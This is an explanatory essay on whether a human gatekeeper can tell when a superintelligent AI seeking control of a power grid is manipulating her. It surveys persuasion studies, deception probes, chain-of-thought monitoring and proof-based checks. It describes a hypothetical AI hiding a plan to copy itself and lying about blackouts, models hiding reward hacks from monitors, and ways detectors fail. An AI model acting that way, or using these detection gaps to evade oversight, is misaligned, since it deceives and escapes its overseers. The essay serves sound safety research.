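These results make it hard to believe that the best human persuaders are near the limit of what text can do. World-class debaters moved opinion less than twice as far as random members of the public, and AIs moved it about 50% further than the debaters did. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Since even world-class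 debaters left that much room for improvement, there is no obvious reason to think that today's AIs have reached the limit.

Yudkowsky argues, more radically, that people who imagine resisting a superintelligence should picture a computer security expert who treats the brain as a system made of parts and searches for any input that produces the wanted output. They usually picture a better salesman, whom they can keep refusing. Security researchers often find attacks that outsiders would have called impossible. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, they recovered a secret key from a phone by filming the power light of a pair of speakers, which someone guarding the phone would not have thought to cover. The speakers shared a USB hub with the phone, and their light dimmed very slightly as the phone worked, in a pattern that revealed the key.

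People notice a guilt trip because they have experienced guilt trips before. If a superintelligence found an influence that resembled none of the tactics people know, Ines would have nothing to recognise, and she would miss it for the same reason the phone's owner would miss the light. Yudkowsky adds that the AI might let her win an argument so that she concludes she is immune to persuasion and keeps talking without precautions.

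Like the AI-box games, the analogy is a reason not to assume an attack is impossible because we can't imagine it, but it doesn't show that human minds contain flaws that anyone could exploit so precisely through text. The researchers with the camera understood the circuits well and could measure one device for an hour as it repeated the same operation. A persuader can't ask Ines to make the same decision thousands of times. It could practise on other people or on a simulation of her, but it would have to know how closely they resembled her. Yudkowsky also accepts that a superintelligence would have limits, such as the speed of light, so the disagreement is about whether those limits rule out reliably controlling a person through conversation.

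### The case for a ceiling

In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that we seriously underrate ordinary people's judgement and that fears about misinformation are exaggerated. He reasons partly from evolution. Listeners must benefit from communication on average, or they would have evolved to stop listening, so people should have ways of checking what they hear. Mercier thinks they do, since people are sceptical of claims that conflict with their existing beliefs, especially from unfamiliar sources, and most propaganda and advertising campaigns have achieved little.

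This is good evidence about mass persuasion by humans, but it applies less well to Ines. An AI can reply to each of her doubts, which most propaganda can't do. It will also become a familiar source if she works with it every day and it is usually right. Mercier himself says people are bad at noticing when two apparently independent sources are really one, and an AI could exploit this. Any defences people evolved against each other could also fail against a speaker that doesn't tire, hesitate or forget what it said.

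Others point out that AI hasn't been as persuasive in the real world as in experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI is cheaper, but not by enough to suggest that voters can't resist it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives impressions of AI's real-world performance more weight than the experiments, and places current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

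The effects also fade. A follow-up survey to the contest with debaters, in September 2026, questioned many of the same people five to ten months after their conversations. The AIs' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinion was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

Getting people's attention and keeping them persuaded matter a great deal in an election, but much less with a gatekeeper like Ines. The AI already has her attention, because listening to it is her job, and if she signs tonight, it doesn't matter whether she still agrees in ten months. In those respects, her situation is closer to a laboratory experiment than to the outside world. But she would face higher stakes and be more suspicious than a participant in an experiment, and both should help her.

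Laboratory tests may also understate what AIs can do, because researchers can't ethically let AIs use every method. According to Linch, Zurich researchers covertly posted replies written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts did better than 98% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's test, where contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments on similar topics, it had reached only about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, but the AI on Reddit had also posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor, which few ethics boards would have allowed.

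A superintelligence talking with Ines would face two other limits. First, if much of AI's present advantage comes from supplying more information, there isn't much more to gain that way. Ines already needs about a minute to read a 294-word reply, so writing faster wouldn't help. Second, to do much better, a superintelligence would have to choose its words better, and personal tailoring hasn't yet helped much. Simon describes an experiment with 19 models and more than 42,000 people in the UK. Packing answers with facts and training models specifically to persuade both helped, but adapting answers to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference. Model size mattered less than persuasion training, so persuasive ability doesn't simply rise with general ability.

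The second limit is that controlling a listener precisely requires predicting how they will respond, and current models aren't good at that. Shen and colleagues gave four models the full text of each conversation and the person's initial belief, and asked them to predict the final belief. Predicted and actual changes correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46, so the best model explained only about a fifth of the variation in how much people changed their minds. Adding the person's age, job, personality scores and moral values didn't consistently help. The rest of the variation may be noise that no speaker could predict from a chat, or patterns that these models, none of them recent, were too weak to detect. Only the noise would limit a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much of the variation is noise.

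### The price of concealment

Even if a superintelligence persuaded people much better than current AIs do, they might notice it more often, because stronger influence could leave more traces. Whether they do depends on how much influence an AI has to give up to avoid being noticed, and whether more capable AIs have to give up less. If even the most capable AIs have to give up a lot, people will often notice when one pushes them hard enough to change a major decision. But if the amount falls to almost nothing as AIs become more capable, people will be least likely to notice the most capable manipulators.

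In the experiment with books, the openly persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 points compared with the neutral chatbot, and the one that hid its intent raised it by 14. Detection accuracy, measured from the same baseline, rose by 14 points with open persuasion and 6 with hidden persuasion. Hiding intent therefore reduced both effects by about 60%. By this rough estimate, the chatbot that hid its intent was about as noticeable as the open one for each person it won over. It seems to have avoided detection mainly by persuading less. It tailored its pitch less often, added fewer caveats to the other books and wrote descriptions of more equal length, and these changes in style statistically accounted for almost all of the drop in persuasion.

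Sabour and colleagues' results suggest that an AI can become less noticeable while losing much less influence than the chatbots selling books did. The AI without psychological tactics led as many people to harmful options as the AI with them, and fewer people seem to have noticed it in the financial cases. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, Gemini also changed about as many minds with far fewer manipulative cues. The difference may be that these researchers chose the tactics, and some didn't work, so dropping those didn't make the AI less persuasive. The chatbots selling books chose their own methods, so they lost sales when they toned these down. An AI that could tell which of its habits persuaded people and which ones people noticed could drop the noticeable habits and stay as persuasive, as long as they weren't the same habits.

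None of these experiments shows whether this drawback shrinks as AIs become more capable. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between their five models in any version of the experiment, but this is only weak evidence that capability doesn't matter. The models were all recent, and with only about 80 people per model in each version, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of around 20 percentage points or more.

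A better experiment would compare several generations of models from the same developer. Each model would try to steer people towards options known to be worse for them, within safe limits, under instructions ranging from open persuasion to complete concealment. Some people would talk to an honest version of the same model, so that the researchers could measure false alarms. Everyone would say whether they suspected steering before making their choice, and would earn money for being right, because a real gatekeeper has a strong reason to look for steering. The researchers could then plot each generation's influence against how often people noticed the steering, and compare how much influence the generations had at the same rate of noticing.

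This would need many more people than the existing studies had. Suppose hiding the steering reduces one model's influence by 60% and a newer model's by 40%, with effects as large as those in the book experiment. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 800 people per model in the concealed version alone. The result would also depend on how strongly the models were pushed to hide their steering. Telling a model to be subtle is a weak test, because a model trained on feedback about what people had noticed would probably hide it better.

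If people noticed the same amount of influence less often with each generation of models, that would be strong evidence that they will notice more capable AIs less. If the rate stayed the same, we could be somewhat more confident that people would notice the next generation's influence, but not a superintelligence's, because it might use a kind of influence that none of the tested models could.

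## Can the conversation alone reveal manipulation, or must someone look inside the AI?

Suppose the company that runs the grid gives a team of analysts the full transcript of Ines's conversation with the AI, but no access to the AI's internal computation. They have months to study the transcript, and the AI can't hurry or flatter them. Could they tell whether the AI manipulated Ines?

The analysts could detect manipulation from the conversation alone if the AI wrote something that an honest AI wouldn't have written. But in the last version of the conversation, everything the AI wrote was accurate, and it hid only its plan to copy itself. An honest AI that knew the same facts about the grid could have written the same words. In that case, the analysts couldn't tell the two AIs apart by reading the conversation.

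### The equivalence argument

A person or program testing a transcript for manipulation can use only the text. If an honest speaker and a manipulative one would produce every possible transcript with the same probability, the test will flag both equally often, so its result is no evidence of honesty or manipulation.

Detection is also limited when the manipulator talks almost, but not exactly, like the honest speaker. Any test flags some set of transcripts as suspicious. Let d be the largest difference, over all such sets, between the two speakers' chances of producing a transcript in the set. Then a test's chance of flagging the manipulator can exceed its chance of flagging the honest speaker by at most d. If d is five percentage points and a test wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations, it catches at most 6% of manipulative ones. Small differences can add up if the AI manipulates people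 in thousands of conversations, but not if it does so only on the one occasion when it asks for control.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) calls this kind of problem indistinguishability, where different causes lead to the same observations and no amount of data can reveal the cause. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests. If a safe AI and an unsafe one behave alike in one kind of test, running more tests of that kind won't tell them apart. An AI that adapts to being tested also helps determine what the testers see.

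### A proof about made-up answers

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) proves two theorems along these lines about fabrication, in which a language model makes up an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

They imagine someone asking a model what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model reports its conclusion, and if there is no such researcher, an honest model declines to answer. Suppose honesty requires doing this at least 90% of the time in each case. A model that sees only the question must behave the same way in both cases, so it would have to answer at least 90% of the time and decline at least 90% of the time, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for any required probability above 50%.

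That theorem limits a speaker who lacks information. In the second theorem, the model can look things up, so it could behave differently in the two worlds, but it learns from a supervisor who sees only its text and can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking the Yamamoto study would exceed that limit, the supervisor sees the same text in both worlds and gives the same reward, so training can't teach the model to answer in one world and decline in the other. Adding more supervisors doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on, and a second AI that reads only the transcript faces a similar limit.

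Mason and Anand checked their formal results by computer, and they say the open question is whether their definitions fit real systems. Neither theorem involves a speaker's aim, and an AI that invents a study may not know that it is wrong, whereas a manipulator often knows the truth. The equivalence argument still applies to manipulation, because it doesn't matter why two speakers produce the same text. But the second theorem assumes that checking the claim takes more resources than the supervisor has, so it doesn't apply to claims that a supervisor can check.

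Current models don't fully meet the assumption that the texts look alike, either. Made-up answers tend to be longer, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.63 in Mason and Anand's tests. The AUC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen made-up answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models also stated the most confidence when they were making things up. Treating low confidence as suspicious gave an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing, so treating high confidence as suspicious would have given 0.64 to 0.72. These are habits of particular models, and further training could change them.

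### Hidden aims and checkable content

The analysts couldn't tell from the text whether the AI's false answer about blackouts was a mistake or a lie, but Ines doesn't need to know which it was. She can refuse to sign once the trial logs show that the answer is wrong. Likewise, a librarian can find out whether the Yamamoto study exists without knowing anything about the model.

Checking the content of what the AI says doesn't help when the only problem is its plan to copy itself. The statement "It is safe to give me control" is partly a claim about the AI, and nobody can check that part against the logs.

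How much the AI's hidden aims matter therefore depends on what it asks for. If it recommends a new setting for a transformer, the engineers can test the setting and install it themselves, so a bad motive could do harm only through a fault that their tests miss. If it asks to run the switches, Ines mainly needs to know its motives. A gatekeeper who can't see an AI's aims can still accept a good deal of work from it, but has much less reason to give it control.

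### Is the safety of an AI unverifiable in general?

Some writers argue that nobody can verify an advanced AI by any method, including looking inside it. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) reasons that a proof is only as trustworthy as whatever checked it, that the checker also needs checking, and that this chain typically ends with one person whose thinking nobody can verify. For an AI's advice about the grid, that person might be Ines, whom the AI may be manipulating.

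The regress rules out certainty, but Ines could not have had that anyway. Yampolskiy accepts that more checking can bring "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", and applies the point to his own argument, which he calls probably correct. But as with the followers of Goldman's guru, an extra check adds assurance only if it would catch mistakes the others missed.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, relies on theorems about computation, including Rice's theorem from 1953. According to Rice's theorem, no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never giving a certain answer, unless all programs have the property or none do. Such a method could also determine whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which Turing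 proved impossible. Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem of Trakhtenbrot's to argue that a similar limit applies even though real computers are finite, because no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems. Another of the paper's theorems is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can always predict whether a system that rewrites itself and is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

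These theorems concern methods that must work for every system, but Ines has only one AI to judge. For any one program, "Is it safe?" has a fixed answer, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer about her AI. Ines can't tell which one is right, but the example shows that undecidability isn't what stops her from judging a single system. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that an exhaustive search could answer the question for one fixed, finite system.

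In practice, a model can write too many different messages for anyone to check them all. If it chooses from 50,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words), it can write about 10^4,699 different messages of 1,000 tokens. Gumbau Mezquita shows that some properties of a fixed system would remain infeasible to check in the worst case, but adds that not every property is so hard to check.

Gumbau Mezquita sums up these limits as a trilemma. No verification method can be sound (it never passes an unsafe system), complete (it passes every safe one) and fast enough to use, all at once. A gatekeeper doesn't need completeness. If Ines approves only systems that pass a strict check, she'll turn down some safe ones, but she won't be attempting anything the theorems show to be impossible. If the AI later rewrites itself, she can keep the new version switched off until it passes too. Whether anyone can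 build a strict check that a useful AI would pass is an engineering question that Rice's theorem doesn't settle.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that theorems like Rice's rule out 100% guarantees. The equivalence argument is a more serious problem for Ines. When it applies, the transcript gives her no information about the AI's aims, so she needs to observe something else to learn anything about them.

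### Signs of uncertainty inside the model

If two AIs would write the same words to Ines tonight but act differently once they had control, something inside them must differ, so the information missing from the transcript exists. It may still be unreadable. It may also play no part in the conversation, since an AI might form a plan to copy itself only after it gets control, and then nothing it computes tonight would contain the plan.

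One simple internal signal is entropy. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are, so it is higher when many tokens are plausible than when one is almost certain. Mason and Anand tested entropy on four small models with 200 questions, half of them answerable and half designed to make the models invent something. Entropy reached an AUC of 0.757, while no combination of text features got above 0.70.

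They also tried using entropy to decide which answers to check. With no checking, the models did the right thing 75.8% of the time. Checking the 30% of answers with the most suspicious entropy, and withdrawing any that were made up, raised this to 90.2%. Choosing answers at random would have given about 83%, and choosing the longest gave 87.6%, so most of the improvement didn't require looking inside the models.

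A bigger limitation for Ines is that entropy measures uncertainty, and a deliberate lie may not involve any. If the AI knew about the two blackouts and said "None", it could have been sure of the truth and equally sure of what it was going to say. Entropy already fails to catch made-up citations, which models produce more confidently than real ones.

She might not be able to see the entropy anyway. Mason and Anand note that early commercial models gave users token probabilities but recent ones often don't. When a company keeps these signals to itself, everybody else has to trust its report of them.

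### Probes for deception

A more direct method is to look for deception itself. As a language model works, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to give a score. Researchers choose the weights using examples they have already labelled honest or deceptive. The probe takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged.

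According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception that were not in the training examples. But the paper also cites failures, including one in which the average AUC across four models fell to 0.376 on material from outside the training domain, which is worse than guessing.

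*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows one way a probe can do worse than guessing. If researchers train a probe to recognise true answers using only conversations in which the model answers truthfully, the true answer always matches the answer the model is about to give, so the probe may learn to track either. When the model lies, a probe that tracks the model's upcoming answer gets almost everything backwards. In the experiment, probes trained this way scored near zero on deceptive answers. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive conversations scored a perfect 1.000 at the same layer, even on a model trained to answer falsely in every test of a certain kind, so that layer still contained information about the truth. The experiment doesn't show that this explains the earlier failures, which the researchers didn't try to reproduce.

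A probe with a high AUC can also miss many deceptive records when it is set to raise few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents that used tools and worked under pressure. The probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive records when set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when set to flag 1%. A probe that also covered concealment and equivocation, which are closer to selective disclosure and paltering, had an AUC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

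These false-alarm rates are for single turns, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over a conversation. If each turn of an honest conversation has a 2% chance of setting off the probe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 turns is about 64%. The stricter setting misses most deception. Even if its 1% false-alarm rate held for a whole conversation, hearing no alarm would lower the odds that the AI was deceptive by less than a fifth.

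The probe in *AgentDecept* also judged Gemini from the outside. The researchers fed records of Gemini's behaviour to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. Those records were the probe's only evidence about Gemini, so the equivalence argument still applies. To get past that argument, Ines would need a probe that reads the activations of the AI she is talking to.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

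Even a perfect lie detector would miss a danger that the AI knows about if Ines never asks about it. Getting the AI's knowledge out directly would be better. Alignment researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set it out in 2021.

Suppose engineers train a program, called a reporter, to read the AI's activations and answer questions such as "Will this repair hold?" They can train it only on questions whose answers they know. One possible reporter translates the information in the activations. Another answers with what it predicts the engineers would conclude from their own evidence. Both get every training question right. They disagree only when the AI has correct information about something the engineers would get wrong. Ines needs the reporter for exactly those cases, which come up only after training is over.

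The equivalence argument applies here too, because the training data can't distinguish an honest reporter from one that repeats human beliefs, even though both have full access to the AI's activations. The probe that learned what the model was about to say had the same problem, which the researchers solved by adding conversations in which the model lied and they knew the truth. Researchers can't easily do the same for facts that only a superintelligence knows. They could still look for a training method that makes the honest reporter easier to learn, or question the reporter about facts they have hidden from the people who label its training data.

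### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can often read this text, called a chain of thought. It can be very informative, since a model may write down a plan that it never mentions in its answer. But the chain of thought is still text that the model produces, and training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

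Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words about hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading didn't cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

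A developer who counted mentions of hacking would have thought the model was improving while it got worse. But the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. Ines should take it very seriously if her AI wrote in its reasoning that it planned to copy itself. The absence of such a remark should reassure her only slightly, and even less if the AI's training had penalised such remarks.

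Other developers have made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case at OpenAI and mostly agrees with the company's analysis, including its evidence that the accident hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. So the damage isn't inevitable. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is more critical. It argues that such accidents may lead developers to miss misbehaviour or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for error, and that later models could partly inherit the problem if they learn from earlier models' reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on reading the reasoning.

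Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet. The more control a model has, the more its reasoning resembles the rest of the transcript as something the model can shape.

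### The missing examples

Researchers have to train and test any detector on examples with known answers, whether it reads the transcript, the activations or the written reasoning. For today's AIs, they can get these examples by telling a model to manipulate people, as they did in the experiment with books. There are no labelled examples of superhuman manipulation, and it is hard to see who could label them. If the manipulation fools everyone who examines it, they will label it honest, and a detector trained on those labels would learn to do the same.

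Labelling is hard even when the subject is much simpler. Mason and Anand asked models questions for which they knew whether an answer existed, but their first program for judging the replies was right only 68.8% of the time. For instance, it failed to recognise "not a real syndrome" as a correct reply. Their improved method agreed with a human reviewer on 75 of 80 items, but the reviewer was one of the paper's authors. Nobody has a similar answer key for checking a superintelligence's advice.

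Developers could wait for harm to appear and then label the conversations that led to it as manipulative, but this would only catch harm that people notice and trace back to the AI. They could also order a superintelligence to manipulate volunteers in a controlled experiment. They would know what they had told it to do, but not whether it had tried its best, and an AI with hidden aims would have a reason to hold back.

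The most practical substitute is to train a detector on weaker AIs and test it on stronger ones whose instructions the researchers know. Success in these tests is some reason to trust the detector on the next model, but not on a superintelligence. Comparing how often people notice steering by successive generations of models has the same limit.

The shortage affects honest examples too. *AgentDecept* could set its probe to a 2% false-alarm rate because it had turns it treated as neutral. To do the same for a superintelligence, Ines's engineers would need conversations in which they already knew it was honest.

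## Which claims can a weaker mind check without trusting the speaker?

Ines can check some of a superintelligence's claims even though nobody can reliably tell whether its advice is honest or manipulative. Suppose a storm has cut off 40 districts, and the AI gives her an order for reconnecting them that it says will never overload a line. There are about 8 × 10^47 possible orders, far too many to try, but to check this one she only has to compare the load on each line with its limit at each of the 40 steps. If her own engineers measured the loads and limits, the AI's cleverness and motives don't affect the result.

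### Finding and verifying

Finding an answer can be much harder than verifying it. In computer science, NP is the class of claims that a computer can verify quickly when given the right evidence, however hard that evidence was to find. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) describes these as the claims that have written proofs in the ordinary sense, meaning that every true claim has a proof that the checker accepts and no false claim does.

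The AI's reconnection order is a proof of this kind. But if the AI says that no order works, so some districts must stay dark, it has no single order to show Ines. She could try a million orders, find that each one overloads a line, and still know almost nothing about the rest. Claims that something doesn't exist often have no known short written proof.

In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff found a way to check some claims like this by changing what counts as a proof. In an interactive proof, the checker asks the speaker questions, chosen partly at random, and accepts a small chance of error.

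### Catching a false claim with a coin

A well-known example comes from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, published in 1991. Suppose Ines has two wiring diagrams, with dots for substations and lines for cables, but no labels. The AI says they show different networks. If they showed the same network, it could prove that by matching up the dots. To show that they differ, it would have to rule out every possible matching, and in 1991 nobody knew of a short written proof that worked for all such pairs. (Computers settle most ordinary cases quickly, so Ines wouldn't really need the AI for this one.)

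She can test the claim like this:

1. She flips a coin where the AI can't see it. Heads picks the first diagram and tails picks the second.
2. Her computer shuffles the dots of that diagram at random, keeping the lines attached, and shows the AI only the shuffled copy.
3. The AI says which diagram the copy came from.
4. If it is wrong, she rejects its claim. If it is right, she repeats the test with a new coin flip and a new shuffle.

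If the diagrams differ, the copy matches only one of them, and a capable enough AI will always answer correctly. If they show the same network, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other. The copy contains no information about the coin, so the AI can only guess, and it has a one-half chance of being wrong in each round. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

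That figure is the procedure's soundness error, the highest probability that it accepts a false claim, whatever the speaker does. When Ines judged the AI by how convincing it sounded, she didn't know how often it could convince her of something false. Here she knows the chance of being fooled is below one in a million, even if the speaker has unlimited intelligence. If she started out 5% sure that the diagrams differed, 20 correct answers should make her more than 99.99% sure.

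The AI also can't manipulate the checker's feelings, because it only says "first" or "second" 20 times. Vadhan points out that when the claim is true, the checker learns only how her own coin landed from each correct answer. Any other answer would make the AI fail. The gap in ability doesn't prevent the check either, since the checker needs the AI only because it can work out something she can't.

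The calculation assumes that the AI knows nothing about the coin. If the AI could watch her desk through a camera or predict her random number generator, it could pass every round even with two identical networks. Goldreich and colleagues cite a result by Goldwasser and Sipser that any interactive proof can be redesigned so that the checker's coin flips are public. Even then, the AI must not be able to predict them.

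### How far interactive proofs reach

Interactive proofs cover far more than wiring diagrams. A theorem from around 1990, written IP = PSPACE, shows that they can establish exactly the claims a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took an astronomically long time. Researchers believe this class is much larger than NP.

For example, Ines might ask whether operators could keep the hospital supplied through any ten failures in a row, choosing a response after each one. If any of 100 lines could fail at each stage, a written plan might need responses for 10^20 sequences of failures. By the theorem, a sufficiently powerful speaker could instead convince her computer that the operators could do it, in a fairly short exchange, if she had an exact model of the grid.

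Roughly, the checker turns the claim into an equation about polynomials (expressions such as x² + 3x). Two different polynomials of low degree have the same value at only a few points, so if the AI gives a false polynomial, its value will almost certainly be wrong at a point the checker picks at random. The AI then has to defend that false value with another false polynomial. This continues until the claim is simple enough for the checker to verify by direct calculation.

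The theorem assumes that the speaker has unlimited computing power. A real superintelligence would have limits, so it might know that the hospital was safe but be unable to carry out the proof. Researchers have extended interactive proofs to debates between two AIs, which can in theory settle hard questions with less work from the judge.

### Proofs and arguments

Some checking methods are safe only against speakers with limited computing power. Cryptographers call these methods arguments, to distinguish them from interactive proofs (Thaler 2022, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*). In an argument, a false claim can have a "proof" that the checker would accept, but finding it should take an enormous amount of computation.

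People accept this weakness because arguments can take much less computation to check. Suppose Ines wants to check that the AI ran a huge simulation as she specified. The AI first rewrites the record of its computation in a form where a false result would show up in a large share of random spot checks. It then sends her a fingerprint, a short string calculated from the whole record. Her computer picks a few places at random, and the AI shows her the record's contents there and that they match the fingerprint. Since the AI sent the fingerprint first, it shouldn't be able to change the record to suit the places picked.

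But there are many more possible records than fingerprints, so some different records must share a fingerprint. The check works only if the AI can't find such records. Nobody has proved that finding them is hard for any fingerprint method, and a proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. A superintelligence that discovered a fast way to find them could pass the check with a false result, without anything in the exchange looking wrong.

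A company can reasonably assume that its suppliers won't solve a problem that cryptographers have failed to solve for decades. That assumption is riskier for Ines, because a superintelligent AI is the speaker most likely to solve the problem. The 20 rounds with the coin don't depend on that assumption, so for an irreversible decision she should prefer a proof to an argument when she can get one.

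### Proof checkers

Most mathematical claims that a gatekeeper might care about don't need an interactive exchange, because the AI can write down the whole proof. The proof may be too long for any person to read, but a program called a proof checker can verify that every step follows from fixed axioms or earlier steps. Proof checkers can be small enough for people to inspect. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a 300-line checker for a system called MetaMath.

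In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long. No researcher directed them, but they started with a list of milestones and 47 proved lemmas from the first project.

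Reading the September proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was already working on his own formal proof, compiled the code and checked it by computer instead of reading it all. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that "it checks out". When Andrew Wiles announced the original proof in 1993, expert reviewers took about two months to find a critical gap, at a step the proof checker Lean would have rejected.

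Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right, so he says mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about the theorem from the project. The project matters to a gatekeeper because people confirmed an AI-written proof without having to trust the AI, even though the proof was far too long for them to read.

They did have to check the file for gaps and added axioms. Lean lets authors mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it later, or add their own axioms, so a file can look finished when it isn't. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has no such gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A superintelligence might also look for a bug in the checker itself. Ines could make such a bug harder to exploit by running the proof through several checkers written by different people.

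### Does the theorem say what Ines meant?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they think it means. The lecture notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* distinguish between whether a statement is provable and whether it is faithful to the intended claim.

Suppose Ines wants a proof that supply will always cover demand. The AI writes this in Lean as "supply minus demand is never less than zero" and represents both as natural numbers, in megawatts. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. The statement is therefore true of every grid, even one with no supply. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but Ines still wouldn't know whether supply will always cover demand.

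An AI could also prove that the grid is stable whenever ten conditions hold, although no real grid could meet all ten. Every part of the theorem might look reasonable, and its proof would be valid.

Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually safe from this problem because its statement is one line about whole numbers. Mathematicians had already written that statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and a program confirmed that the September proof established it. Ines could copy this by having her engineers write the statement before the AI starts on the proof. She could also have a separate program translate the formal statement back into English, because relying on the AI that wrote it would mean trusting the speaker again.

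Even a faithful statement about a power grid would be far harder to read than Fermat's Last Theorem. It would have to define lines, loads, faults and repairs, and a mistake in any definition could change what the theorem means. The proof would apply only to a model of the grid, and people would need measurements to check whether that model is accurate.

### Why nobody can simply prove that the AI is safe

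The claim that matters most to Ines, "It is safe to give me control", has no agreed formal statement. To write one, she would have to specify every kind of harm that counts, over what period, and how the AI's commands could cause it through machines and people. A checker can't help her decide whether her list is complete.

Ines can state narrower requirements. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with problems that are easier to specify than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. She could ask for a proof that the switching computers never send data over their link to the outside world. If the proof held for the real machines, the AI couldn't copy itself out through that link, though Ines still wouldn't know whether it had planned to.

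Tegmark and Omohundro want to build much more of the world on proofs that can be checked. Hardware would run only programs that carried a proof of meeting its safety requirements, and even an AI that nobody understood could be made to supply proofs for the actions it recommended. Their strongest argument is that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They add that if a system has no proof of safety, a hostile AI will very probably find its weakness.

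The argument is right about mathematics, but "provably impossible" always means impossible according to some description of the system. Researchers recovered a phone's cryptographic key by filming a speaker's power light, a route that a description of the phone's software would have left out. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to hardware to close such routes, but somebody still has to think of what to include. They say humans should write the requirements with help from AI. An AI with hidden aims could leave out the requirement that would have stopped it.

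### Accepting only proofs

People could let a superintelligence communicate only through proofs. In the strictest version, people choose a theorem and the AI tries to prove it. A sealed checker outputs only whether the proof is valid, and people then destroy the proof without reading it.

This would protect Ines from most of what has worried her so far. She would never see any language from the AI, so it wouldn't matter whether she could recognise manipulative language. The AI couldn't flatter her, mention her father or give her a false proof that she was too tired to question.

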